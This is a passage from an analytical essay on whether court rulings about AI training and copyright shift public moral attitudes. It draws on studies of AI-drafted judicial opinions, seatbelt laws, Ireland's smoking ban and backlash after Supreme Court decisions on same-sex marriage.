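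| Passed off an AI-generated story as his own | Ambiguous | 86% |
| Posted fan fiction and credited the original author | Illegal | 4% |

In Darcy and colleagues' study, participants condemned legal and illegal plagiarism almost equally, and hardly any minded the illegal fan fiction. Whether credit was given therefore predicted their judgements much better than legality did. But the example stories published with the study did not mention the law, so participants had to guess whether the copying was legal, if they thought about the law at all. The study showed that people's intuitions differ from copyright law, but it did not test whether telling people about the law would change those intuitions, which Huang did test for driverless cars.

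The AI story is about a user who deceives a magazine, not a developer who trains a model. By analogy, though, a fair use ruling would not resolve an illustrator's complaint that an image generator reproduces her style without naming her. Crediting the artists might reduce such complaints more than a win in court would, but it would not address objections about consent or lost income.

### When a judge uses AI

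Courts may also lose moral influence if judges use AI to write their rulings. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, has said he put a ChatGPT summary of an area of law into a judgment and found it "jolly useful". *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) reports a survey and two experiments on how people respond to judges using AI in this way.

*Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) describes three versions of a case about the permitted use of a public park, all with the same ruling text. In the first, the court relied on its own deliberation. In the second, it used AI for legal research. In the third, an AI system did the research and drafted the opinion, which the court merely approved.

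Participants gave the AI-drafted opinion significantly less moral authority. They also thought it was less able to shape moral beliefs and less connected to prevailing social norms. Using AI only for research caused a smaller loss. Avery found the same pattern for statutes and concludes that people treat human authorship as part of what gives law its authority.

Other studies have found no such loss of legitimacy. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots*, a nationally representative survey in Kenya, found that people considered AI's influence on legal outcomes no less legitimate than a human clerk's. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a study in which people judged rulings that relied on AI research as legitimate as those that relied on human research. The exception was a small bias against AI in a case about sleeping in a station.

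The results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Avery compared a court that used AI with a court that did its own work, while the other studies compared AI help with human help. Some of Avery's participants may have disliked that the judge delegated the work, rather than that the judge used AI. Adding a condition in which a human clerk drafted the whole opinion would help separate these explanations. The studies also used different measures, and a person can accept a ruling as legitimate without giving it much moral authority.

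Avery's participants rated an opinion's capacity to shape moral beliefs. They did not report changes in their own beliefs, so the results don't show that AI-drafted rulings change fewer minds. Any loss of influence would also depend on people knowing that AI was used. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants tried to tell whether a human or a language model had written a justification. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. If a judge openly used a chatbot to decide whether training chatbots is fair use, critics of AI would have an obvious reason to discount the ruling, but nobody has tested such a case.

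### From "wrong" to "allowed"

A permissive ruling could plausibly persuade some people who think AI training is wrong that it is acceptable. Those who objected because they thought the companies were breaking the law are the most likely to change their minds. Someone who calls training "theft" because she believes it is illegal loses that argument if a court holds that it is fair use. Objections about consent or credit would remain.

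A ruling on AI training probably changes few people's moral judgement. In one of Kara-Yakoubian's experiments, legality had the most influence when it agreed with local social norms, and no significant effect when the two conflicted. In YouGov's 2024 poll, more Americans opposed training AI on the open internet than supported it. People who know this would see a ruling for a developer as conflicting with the social norm, so it may affect them less than people who wrongly believe that most others approve of training.

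There is much less reason to expect a permissive ruling to make training seem right. In Huang's driverless car experiment, more people answered "required" when the law required the car to minimise casualties, but a fair use ruling does not require companies to do anything. If such a ruling moves people towards neutral judgements, it could even make some enthusiasts less likely to think that companies have a duty to build AI as fast as possible, although probably few people hold that view.

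Researchers would need better questions to distinguish reluctant tolerance from warm approval. "Permissible" can cover both, and some people may take it to mean "legal". In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) questioned the common assumption that words such as "wrongness" and "permissibility" are interchangeable in studies of moral judgement. On a single scale from immoral to moral, the average rating could rise after a ruling because critics became less hostile or because people who were already comfortable with AI became more enthusiastic. A survey about AI training would therefore have to ask separately whether companies may do it, whether it is a good thing to do, and whether they owe authors anything.

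## Smoking bans, seatbelt laws and attitudes that follow behaviour

A law can also change behaviour first and attitudes later. A driver who thinks seatbelts are pointless may start wearing one to avoid a fine, and a year later she may feel uneasy driving without it. Bilz and Nadler, in *Law, Moral Attitudes, and Behavioral Change*, describe the reverse, where lawmakers can change attitudes to change behaviour.

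Several things could change her mind. She may get used to the belt and stop noticing it, or find it less uncomfortable than she had feared. She may see other drivers wearing theirs. She may also come to believe that belts work because she doesn't like to think she does something pointless every morning. Psychologists call this self-justification. None of this requires her to trust lawmakers or know what they meant to express.

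Researchers have studied how attitudes follow behaviour after seatbelt laws and smoking bans, but apparently not after court rulings on AI, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy.

### Seatbelts

Seatbelt laws can change behaviour quickly. According to Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, the Australian state of Victoria required people in the front seats to wear belts if the car had them. In the law's first year, about 75% of drivers in cars with belts wore them.

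In 1971, Swedish researchers developed a questionnaire with 368 car owners on their opinions about wearing a seatbelt. It covered discomfort, inconvenience, worry, risk and the belt's effect. Sweden made belts compulsory in 1975, and in 1976 the researchers gave the questionnaire to 526 car owners from the same population. Opinions were more favourable on average than in 1971. The change was large for discomfort and inconvenience, which people can judge for themselves once they wear a belt.

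Drivers who had started wearing belts when the law came in were more favourable, but those who still never wore one were more hostile than non-wearers had been in 1971. Some of that hostility may come from sorting. If the law got mildly reluctant drivers to wear belts, only the most stubborn would still have refused in 1976, so the average non-wearer would have been more hostile even if nobody had changed their mind. Sorting can't explain why attitudes improved among car owners as a whole, although belts may also have become more comfortable in those five years.

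It is hard to tell how much of a seatbelt law's effect comes from the threat of a fine and how much from its message. Hayden, in *Cultural Context and the Impact of Traffic Safety Legislation*, compared two places that began to require belts in 1985. In Illinois, the law met public opposition and a long court challenge, and the police barely enforced it. In Yugoslavia, nobody challenged the law and the police enforced it strictly. Yet far more people complied in Illinois. Strict enforcement was therefore not necessary for compliance, but the two places differed in too many ways to show that the law's message explains the result.

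Depoorter and Tontrup's *Aspirational Laws in Action* came closer to isolating the message, using a randomised field experiment on an unenforced public smoking ban. It found that such a law can make the people it protects more sensitive to violations, regardless of how much the violations harm them or what they think of the law. A non-smoker who used to ignore a cigarette nearby might now feel that the smoker is violating her rights. By analogy, a ruling that developers need artists' consent could make artists angrier about training even if developers ignored it, whereas a fair use ruling would give artists no new right to defend.

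### Ireland's smoking ban

On 29 March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all workplaces, including pubs and restaurants, with few exemptions. For *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues interviewed 769 Irish smokers by telephone shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it. They also interviewed 416 smokers in the UK, which had no such ban at the time, to see what might have happened in Ireland without one.

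| What smokers reported | Ireland before | Ireland after | UK before | UK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People smoking in the pub on their last visit | 98% | 5% | 98% | 97% |
| People smoking indoors at work in the last month | 62% | 14% | 37% | 34% |
| Smoking allowed in their own home | 85% | 80% | 82% | 76% |
| Smoking in the car with non-smokers | 42% | 45% | 38% | 30% |

Smoking in Irish pubs almost stopped after the ban, and smokers' opinions then changed. The share of smokers who wanted a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. Support also grew relative to the UK for all seven kinds of place that Fong and colleagues compared. This is strong evidence that the ban changed attitudes, because the people interviewed were smokers, whom it inconvenienced most.

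Smokers' support for the ban depended on the wording of the question. When interviewers asked whether pubs should allow smoking in all indoor areas, some or none, 46% of Irish smokers chose none. When they asked directly about "the" total ban in pubs, 64% supported it. At least 18% of the smokers therefore supported the existing ban but did not choose it from the list of options. Similarly, a poll after an AI ruling could find that more people are content with the result than would have asked for it.

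### Experience and fairness

Bar workers saw the effects of the Irish smoking ban every day. In *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions*, Pursell, Allwright and colleagues (2007) questioned 220 workers before the ban and a year later. Support for the ban rose from 60% to 77%, and among smokers from 39% to 67%. Before the ban, 78% thought smoke-free bars would be more comfortable to visit, and a year later 91% thought they were.

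Bar workers' support for the ban grew even though the share who thought it would keep customers away, or had done so, also rose, from 42% to 63%. The share who disagreed that the ban was an unfair restriction on smokers rose only from 50% before it began to 56% a year later, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants were volunteers, and Pursell and colleagues had no comparison group, so other events might also have affected the answers.

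Scottish bar workers also changed their minds more about the smoking ban's effect on business than about its fairness. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* reports that, among workers who smoked, the share who thought the ban would hurt or had hurt pubs' business fell from 59% to 22%, while the share who thought it was unfair to smokers fell only from 44% to 36%. Among non-smokers, the average answer about fairness did not change.

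A year of using a chatbot might have a similarly uneven effect. A user can learn whether it saves her time and how often it gets things wrong, but she learns nothing about whether the novelists whose books trained it had a right to refuse. She could end up much happier with the product without changing her mind about how the company made it.

### How a ban can tip a norm

A ban might also change behaviour in places where it does not apply. Nyborg and Rege (2003), in *On Social Norms*, model this mathematically. In their model, smokers decide whether to be considerate, for example by going outside to smoke, which is inconvenient but wins more approval from non-smokers. They assume that non-smokers who are less used to breathing smoke disapprove more strongly of inconsiderate smoking.

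A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Smokers and non-smokers spend half their time together at work and half at home. Going outside to smoke causes a smoker 4 units of inconvenience. Smoking indoors brings her no disapproval if non-smokers breathe smoke all the time, 5 units if they breathe it half the time, and 10 units if they never do.

1. At first, smokers light up everywhere. Non-smokers are used to it and don't disapprove, so no smoker bothers to go outside.
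2. Lawmakers ban smoking at work. Non-smokers now breathe smoke only half the time, so lighting up at home costs 5 units in disapproval. That is more than the 4 units of inconvenience, so smokers start going outside at home too.
3. Non-smokers no longer breathe smoke anywhere, and the cost of lighting up rises to 10 units.
4. Lawmakers repeal the ban. Smokers still go outside, because 10 is more than 4.

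If the burden of going outside were 6 units instead of 4, the ban would make smokers go outside at work but not at home, and they would smoke indoors at work again as soon as lawmakers repealed it. Whether a ban's effect lasts therefore depends on whether it pushes disapproval past the tipping point. The result that the effect can outlast repeal comes from an earlier version of the paper, *The evolution of considerate smoking behavior*, which also reports that Norwegian norms about considerate smoking changed after the country amended its smoking law in 1988.

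The Irish survey is a useful check on the model because it included a comparison country. The share of smokers' homes where people could smoke fell by 5 points in Ireland and by 6 points in the UK, which had no ban. Smoking in the car with non-smokers, which is close to what Nyborg and Rege mean by inconsiderate smoking, fell in the UK but did not change significantly in Ireland. Nine months may have been too short for non-smokers to lose their tolerance of smoke, but these results show no sign that the ban had tipped the norm in private places.

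Even if a norm tips, smokers may not change their attitudes. *The Impact of Public Policy on Social and Moral Norms* distinguishes between people who act for social approval and people who act on their own idea of responsible behaviour. Nyborg and Rege's smokers go outside because of what other people think of them, and they might privately think the fuss is ridiculous.

### Whether opinion changed first

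Lawmakers may ban something because the public has already turned against it, so researchers could mistake an existing trend for an effect of the ban. The New Republic's *Public Opinion On "Smoke-Free" Laws Is Changing* reports that Americans' support for banning smoking in all public places rose from 39% in 2001 to 59% in 2011 in Gallup polls. By then, 27 states and the District of Columbia had banned smoking in nearly all workplaces and public spaces. The bans could have increased support, or growing support could have led to the bans. Pacheco (2011), in *Public Opinion on Smoking and Anti-Smoking Policies*, found that opinion also changed as smoking declined and officials published more reports on its dangers.

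Pacheco's later research suggests that laws and public opinion influence each other. The University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans* (2012) describes a study in which people were more likely to support smoking bans if they lived closer to a state that had one. Politicians in their own state eventually responded to that support by passing a ban too.

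Pacheco (2013), in *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion*, used the different dates on which states banned smoking in restaurants to examine whether laws influence opinion. After a ban, people disliked smokers more and thought second-hand smoke more harmful. People who had lived under a ban for a long time were also more supportive of further restrictions. The different dates make a purely national trend a less likely explanation, but opinion in each state may already have been changing before its ban, as Pacheco's 2012 study gives some reason to suspect.

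Support for smoke-free pubs and bars in New Zealand almost doubled between 2001 and 2005, according to national surveys reported in *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*, so it was probably growing before the ban began in December 2004. But it rose from 56% to 69% between November 2004 and April 2005 alone. If support started at a little over 35% in 2001, it had been growing by roughly 6 points a year, or 2 to 3 points every five months. The ban could therefore explain about 10 of the 13 points, although with 750 people in each survey, the 13-point rise has a margin of error of about 5 points.

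Attitudes can keep changing for years after a law takes effect. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports that smokers' support for smoke-free workplaces rose from 42% before the ban to 54% about a year after it and 69% about five years after it. The later rise is consistent with people growing used to clean air, though some of it may have happened without the ban. Polling only in the month after a law or ruling would miss any such slow change.

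### When resistance fades

People may also accept a rule because it is less bad than they feared. Becker (2025) describes seven studies by Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, which included surveys about workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands. The researchers also ran experiments in the UK and Germany on policies such as a vaccine mandate and taxes on alcohol and meat. According to the British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025), people saw a policy as a greater loss to themselves before it took effect than afterwards, which made them angrier beforehand.

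Certainty seems to matter too. Laurin et al. found that people rationalised a restriction when they thought it was certain to take effect. When people read that the same restriction had a small chance of not taking effect, they resisted it and valued the freedom more than a comparison group did.

Most AI rulings leave opponents room to hope for a different result. Other authors can still sue Meta, and Getty has permission to appeal part of its case against Stability AI. If people respond to unwelcome rulings as they do to restrictions, artists may keep resisting AI training while they think a higher court could help them. A final US Supreme Court decision might lead more of them to accept it, or at least stop fighting it.

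### From a ban to a permission

Smoking bans and seatbelt laws regulate things people do every day in front of others, and the police or pub landlords can enforce them. A ruling that AI training is lawful does not require anyone to change their behaviour. Judge Alsup's decision in *Bartz*, for example, did not make anyone start or stop using Claude.

A permissive ruling can still affect behaviour by helping a product stay on sale. People then have more time to get used to it, just as the non-smokers in Nyborg and Rege's model tolerate smoke because they breathe it every day. Someone who sees AI-generated pictures in every advertisement may eventually stop noticing them. Self-justification might even be stronger for AI than for seatbelts. A driver can tell herself that she wears a belt only to avoid a fine, but a student who chooses to use a chatbot can't explain her choice that way, so she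 has more reason to decide that it is acceptable.

People get used to a product because it is available, and chatbots were available long before any judge ruled on fair use. A ruling for the developer adds to this habit only if the product would otherwise have disappeared or become more expensive. As an example with invented figures, suppose that a defeat would have had a 10% chance of taking a popular chatbot off the market for a year, and that a year of availability raises public approval of AI by 5 percentage points. On average, the developer's victory would then raise approval by only 0.5 points through habit. The effect of availability could also be negative if people disliked what they saw.

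Other parts of the mechanism apply poorly to AI. Irish drinkers could see and smell the difference the ban made on their next visit to the pub, whereas AI companies train models out of public view. Experience with a technology can also make people more hostile to it. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is unlikely to become more favourable to AI as a result.

Research on permissive laws is scarce. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights increased in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, and that attitudes shifted less significantly after the ruling on same-sex marriage. Unlike a smoking ban, both rulings gave people new freedom to act. But comparing polls from before and after a ruling can't show whether people changed their minds because they got used to what the Court had allowed.

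*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* examines something closer to legal permission for an existing practice. Some US states had passed laws that stopped towns from adopting stricter smoking rules. Smokers in those states were less likely than smokers elsewhere to support smoke-free indoor places. Former smokers and people who had never smoked showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the state laws prevented or delayed local debates that would have made smoking less acceptable. Another possible explanation is that legislators passed these laws where smoking was already more popular. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* have not stopped people from debating AI training, so they may not have the effect that the researchers attribute to the state laws.

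The evidence on smoking bans applies more directly to a ruling against an AI company. If Judge Stein ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, millions of people would have to change their habits, and many might resent the change less once it had happened. But they could switch to a rival chatbot the same day, while Irish smokers could not move to a pub that still allowed smoking.

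## Backlash and trust in courts

Americans have not come to accept Supreme Court decisions as reliably as Irish smokers accepted the pub smoking ban, which they came round to within months. The political scientist Thomas Marshall made 46 comparisons of polls from before and after the Court's decisions, and opinion moved away from the Court's position about as often as towards it, as Ura notes in *Backlash and Legitimation* (2014).

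If public opinion changes little overall after a ruling, the ruling may have had little effect. It may also have persuaded some people and hardened others' opposition, or people may have resented it at first and accepted it later. Most of the research on these possibilities is about abortion and same-sex marriage. None of the studies in this section concerns AI, so their findings apply to AI rulings only by analogy.

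### Why people might follow a court or turn against it

Robert Dahl suggested in 1957 that Americans see a unique legitimacy in the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, and that the Court can pass some of that legitimacy on to the policies it upholds. Scholars call this legitimation. Research by James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira helps explain why it might work. Americans usually encounter courts alongside symbols of fairness, such as black robes and the image of blind justice, which encourage them to think of judges as less political than other officials. This builds diffuse support, meaning support for the courts that can survive a decision people dislike.

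Suppose a woman mildly disapproves of AI training and hears that a court she respects has allowed it. Because her objection is weak, she may drop it rather than disagree with the court. But she could also accept that training is lawful and dislike it as much as before.

In a 1989 study of opinion around *Roe v. Wade*, Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki found a different pattern, polarisation, in which a ruling pushes groups further apart. They reported that overall support for abortion did not rise in the year after the decision, but Catholics became more opposed on average and Protestants became more supportive.

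Nadler's argument that people understand law through their groups would explain this result. Catholics and Protestants heard about the same decision, but their clergy, relatives and friends probably gave them different reasons to welcome or fear it. On this view, the text of a ruling matters less than who explains it and whether listeners see that person as part of their group. Later researchers disagreed about when such splits occur. Johnson and Martin argued that the Court's first decision on an issue can divide groups, while later ones may not. Brickman and Peterson replied that the state of public opinion matters more than how many times the Court has ruled.

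The best-known proponents of the backlash account are the legal historian Michael Klarman and the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg. Klarman argued that *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, strengthened hardline segregationists in southern politics. Rosenberg doubted that courts could achieve major social change on their own. After some state courts recognised same-sex marriage, opponents amended state constitutions to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman. This seemed to fit both scholars' warnings, but voters who supported the amendments may already have opposed same-sex marriage. The amendments are therefore better evidence that rulings can provoke a political response than that they change people's opinions.

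Single cases are also hard to interpret. Ura cites a study by Stoutenborough and colleagues of four gay rights cases. Public support for the Court's position rose in 1986, when the Court upheld a state law against gay sex, and fell in 2003, when it struck such laws down. Opinion moved against gay rights in both years, so other events may explain both changes, even though the first looks like legitimation and the second looks like backlash.

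### Backlash followed by slow acceptance

Ura's study suggests that legitimation and backlash can both occur, at different times. Political scientists have found that voters respond to Congress like a thermostat. When policy becomes more liberal, they want it to be less liberal, and vice versa. Ura examined whether they respond to the Supreme Court in the same way.

He measured opinion with an annual index that combines dozens of series of poll questions to estimate how liberal Americans want policy to be in general. He compared the index from 1956 to 2009 with a running total of the Court's liberal decisions minus its conservative ones, counting only cases that reached the front page of the *New York Times*. He also controlled for inflation, unemployment and major laws from Congress.

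One extra liberal decision went with a fall of 0.09 points in liberal mood that year. The fall then faded, and mood eventually settled 0.09 points above where it had started. About 28% of the remaining gap closed each year, which gives a simple formula:

change in mood after k years = 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.72^k

The 0.18 is the gap between the initial fall and the eventual rise, and 0.72 is the share of the gap that remains after each year.

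| Years after the decision | Change in liberal mood (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.04 |
| 2 | about 0 |
| 3 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.08 |

A conservative decision has the opposite effects in the model. In a typical year, the Court issues about five more front-page decisions in one direction than in the other. That is enough to move mood by roughly half a point, first against the Court and later towards it. These changes are modest, since the mood index has a standard deviation of about 4 points.

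Some of Marshall's polls fit the same timetable. Across 18 comparisons, he estimated that opinion started 7.4 points against the Court's position and recovered by 2.2 points for each year before the later poll. At that rate, it would turn in the Court's favour after a little over three years. In Ura's model, opinion did not recover in this way after Congress passed laws. Each major liberal law eventually lowered liberal mood by 0.26 points.

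The early fall could have happened without anyone being angry. A voter who wanted slightly more liberal policy, and just got some from the Court, may ask for less of it elsewhere without changing her views. Ura's index can't distinguish her from a voter who resents the decision. It also measures general political mood, so it doesn't show whether people came to approve of the specific practice the Court allowed.

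Ura tried to account for the fact that the Court also follows public opinion, and got similar results. But he had only 54 yearly observations and found no significant effect for cases that didn't make the front page. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* would not appear in his index, because the Supreme Court has not ruled on either case.

### Same-sex marriage, state by state

American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times between 2004 and 2015, so researchers can compare how opinion changed after each legalisation. Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues did this in 2019. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, anti-gay bias was already stable or falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, then fell about twice as fast afterwards. But in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, bias rose after the Supreme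 Court's *Obergefell* decision legalised it nationwide.

Sloat's *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Actually Changed Americans' Level of Bias* describes the two sources of data. Project Implicit, a website where visitors can test their own biases, supplied responses from 949,664 people between 2005 and 2016. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, added 10,870 respondents from 2008, 2012 and 2016.

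Both surveys measured explicit bias by asking people how warmly they felt towards gay and lesbian people. Project Implicit also has a timed sorting task. If a visitor sorts faster when gay people share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, researchers count the difference as implicit bias. Neither measure shows whether people think same-sex couples should be allowed to marry. The nearest equivalent for AI would be how warmly people feel about AI companies, which could change without affecting whether they think it is legitimate to train AI on novels.

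States did not legalise same-sex marriage at random, so the study can't fully isolate the effect of legalisation. Judges and politicians may have acted first in states where attitudes were about to improve anyway, and Hehman accepts that attitudes and laws could each have influenced the other. Project Implicit also relies on volunteers, and different people visit the site each year. If a ruling led hostile people to take the test in greater numbers, average bias would rise even if nobody had become more hostile.

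The rise in the 15 states is especially uncertain. The data ended in 2016, at most 18 months after *Obergefell*, and a presidential election campaign overlapped with much of that period. Hehman told Sloat that the data could not explain the backlash, and suspected that the backlash had since faded. Bias can also increase without a new marriage ruling. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024*, a 2026 working paper, reports that bias in the United States grew over those years after falling for more than a decade.

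*Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* mentions research in Europe that gives some support to the main finding. In that research, attitudes to gay people also improved much faster after legalisation than before it.

Hehman suggests that people in the 15 states may have felt that the federal policy did not reflect what local people wanted. The study doesn't support the conclusion that people accept laws from their own legislators and resent judges. Massachusetts, the first state to legalise same-sex marriage, did so because its own highest court required it, and judges decided the matter in many of the other states too.

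American copyright law is federal, so no state can choose its own rule on fair use. The closest parallel to those 15 states may be an occupational group such as illustrators, who did not ask for a rule that lets companies train on their drawings. Many illustrators oppose such a rule, so they are a likely group to show backlash if a fair use ruling causes it.

### Looking for backlash and not finding it

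*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash more strictly, as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion against a policy or group in response to an event that threatens the status quo. Under this definition, a brief rise in bias would not count as backlash.

Researchers randomly assigned people to read one of four invented news stories. In one, a court extended gay rights in Oregon, and in another the state legislature did. A third described a gay pride parade, and the comparison group read about gun control. The researchers then asked how warmly participants felt towards gay and lesbian people, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them.

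Two major Supreme Court decisions in favour of gay rights, issued on 26 June 2013, let the researchers check their experiment against real events. UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* reports that the team surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June and put the same questions to a new sample in the days after the decisions.

In *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) found no backlash in an experiment or after real decisions on gay rights. This was also true of people predisposed to dislike gay people, including evangelical Christians.

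In *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, Flores and Barclay surveyed the same people more than once over the same period, so a change in who answered can't explain their results, though it might explain Ofosu's. They found that anti-gay attitudes fell most among residents of states that had introduced same-sex marriage, with little sign of backlash or polarisation. The Williams Institute's summary of the study, *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016), reports no large or long-lasting negative reaction from the public.

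These results conflict with Ofosu's less than they seem to. The Court's 2013 ruling only made the federal government recognise same-sex marriages from states that already allowed them, while *Obergefell* made states such as Texas and Alabama allow them too. So neither Bishin's team nor Flores and Barclay tested the situation in which Ofosu and colleagues saw bias rise. A national sample could also miss a small rise in 15 states, particularly if attitudes improved in the others. After *Obergefell*, Tankard and Paluck found no change in personal attitudes across the country.

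Journalists describe angry opposition to court rulings, even if mass opinion rarely turns against those rulings. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, attribute this opposition to political elites who organise people already on their side. A reporter could therefore see a furious crowd outside a courthouse even when polls showed no change in opinion.

Backlash sometimes appears where a ruling has no legal force. Interviewers for the European Social Survey were working in Israel when the US Supreme Court decided *Obergefell*, so chance largely determined whether someone answered before or after the news. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) found that attitudes to homosexuality were more negative afterwards, especially among women. If this result is reliable, an American ruling on AI training could affect opinion in Britain or Japan, where it isn't binding.

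The Sentience Institute reviewed 121 pieces of research on the Supreme Court and concluded that rulings in favour of a social movement can improve public attitudes, though sometimes only negligibly. It also found that they may encourage substantial backlash. On same-sex marriage, at least, a lasting national backlash looks unlikely. A shorter reaction among people who feel overruled by outsiders is more plausible.

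### Whether it matters that a court decided

None of this shows whether a court's support affects people's beliefs beyond the effect of the policy itself. People might react the same way to a policy from Congress. To find out, researchers can describe the same policy to everyone and randomly vary which institution they say supports it.

In *Explaining Processes of Institutional Opinion Leadership*, Bartels and Mutz (2009) ran an experiment of this kind within a representative national survey, covering several issues. They found that the Supreme Court could strongly move opinion. Congress could also move it under some conditions, and more than earlier researchers had thought. People who changed their minds also thought about the substance of the issue more than the usual theory of mental shortcuts implies. If the same is true of AI, the reasons that journalists quote from a ruling could matter.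 For example, readers might find Alsup's comparison between a model and a human reader persuasive or absurd, regardless of what they think of judges.

Fontana and Braman (2012), in *Judicial Backlash or Just Backlash?*, found a less encouraging result for courts. In the autumn of 2010, they assigned 2,000 American adults to five groups. Four groups read an invented news story in which either the Supreme Court or Congress had protected either same-sex marriage or the right to carry a concealed gun, and the fifth read no story. The stories described how each institution works, with lawyers' arguments and private discussions at the Court, and public hearings and town hall meetings for Congress. Most of those who read a story believed it.

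Neither institution's decisions changed overall support for the policy, but the Court's decisions polarised people more than Congress's did. Participants thought better of an institution when they liked its decision and worse of it when they didn't. This pattern was stronger among people who knew more about the issue.

Fontana and Braman measured participants' values beforehand by asking, for example, whether the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights. The answers generally predicted participants' reactions better than party affiliation did. This is close to what Nadler's theory predicts, though holding certain values is not the same as belonging to a group.

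Those values don't clearly favour either side of an AI copyright case. Someone who believes in free enterprise might want developers left alone but might also believe that authors own what they write. Both sides can be large companies, as in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. By contrast, most Americans in 2010 could probably tell at once which side of the same-sex marriage debate they were on.

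A court may also lose some of its reputation when it influences public opinion. In the 1990s, Jeffery Mondak compared the Supreme Court's reputation to capital, some of which the Court can spend to make an unpopular policy more acceptable. In *The Costs of Policy Legitimation*, Fontana and Krewson (2022) tested this idea in February 2020. They told 281 people that the Court had just upheld the use of race as one factor in university admissions, and compared them with 285 people who read nothing about a decision.

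On average, people who read about the decision were more likely to think the policy constitutional and more likely to support it. But the change was significant only among Democrats, who already tended to favour the policy. Republicans instead became more likely to think that politics drives the Court's decisions and that the Court is out of touch. Democrats thought no better of the Court, even though it had agreed with them.

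The groups are small once divided by party, so the experiment could have missed a modest change among Republicans. The comparison group also read nothing, so the design can't rule out that Democrats would have become just as supportive after reading that a university president had defended the policy.

The Court appears much more persuasive in Bartels and Mutz's experiment than in the other two. The choice of issue may be part of the reason, since many Americans had already taken sides on same-sex marriage, guns and race in university admissions. Ura's review of earlier work suggests that the Court persuades best when people hear enough about a decision and have no strong prior opinion. It quotes Hoekstra's examples of such issues, including property rights and police searches. For someone who has never thought about training data, *Bartz* is probably more like a property case than an abortion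 case.

### Trust by party

A court's ability to legitimize AI deployment depends on people trusting the court, and many Americans do not. Gallup found that the share of Americans with confidence in the country's judicial system and courts fell from 59% in 2020 to 35% in 2024. In its July 2025 poll, 39% approved of the way the Supreme Court was doing its job, including 75% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats. Both polls are now more than a year old.

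Diffuse support for courts as institutions may be higher than these approval figures. But Fontana and Krewson's results suggest that decisions people dislike can lower that support as well as approval of the courts' current work.

The party gap could also reverse if the Court reached more liberal results, but people may be slow to change their view of an institution. The political scientist Stephen Jessee found that the Court had been moving to the right and that the public was slow to notice, according to the Niskanen Center's *Will Supreme Court Opinions Provoke Public Backlash?*

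### Little-known judges and unsettled party lines

Most AI rulings come from trial judges whom few people could name, so research on the Supreme Court probably overstates their influence. Alsup had no national reputation that could make Anthropic seem more legitimate. His ruling also interpreted a copyright statute, while Dahl's theory concerns the Supreme Court's special authority over the Constitution. Still, a trial judge wears the same black robe, so people who trust courts in general may give him the benefit of the doubt, and people who have lost confidence in courts may dismiss him without knowing anything about him.

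Party lines on AI training are still forming, and the rulings so far do little to define them. American journalists often mention which president appointed a judge, which helps readers guess whether they should like a decision. In the AI training cases, Democrats and Republicans can learn very little from it about their party's view of fair use. Alsup, a Clinton appointee, and Chhabria, an Obama appointee, both ruled for developers on training. Bibas, a Trump appointee, ruled against ROSS, and Montgomery-Reeves, a Biden appointee, wrote the appeal decision upholding that result. Trump's Justice Department, however, supports OpenAI.

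People get clearer cues from their occupation than from their political party about how to react to a ruling in favour of an AI developer, since writers and programmers can usually guess how their colleagues will feel about it. Such a ruling is therefore more likely to polarise people by occupation than by party, at least for now.

A ruling in favour of an AI company may change some opponents' opinion of the courts rather than their opinion of AI. An illustrator who hears about the ruling could decide that judges don't understand art, or that they favour the rich. Her opinion of AI training would stay the same, so a pollster who asked only about AI would miss the ruling's effect on her.

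A Supreme Court decision on AI training would reach far more people, who already see the Court in partisan terms. If trust in the Court were still divided by party as it was in 2025, a ruling for developers might reassure Republicans and make Democrats suspicious, even if the two parties had held similar views of AI beforehand. Johnson and Martin's research suggests that the Court's first decision on the subject could divide people most.

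## Public opinion on AI before and after the rulings

In the available polls, more people oppose than support training AI on other people's work, and most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pollsters have asked directly about AI training and chatbots, whereas most research on how law changes opinion covers other subjects. But they have hardly ever asked about courts, so their results show the views a ruling would have to change and give very little evidence of whether any ruling has changed them.

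### Training without permission

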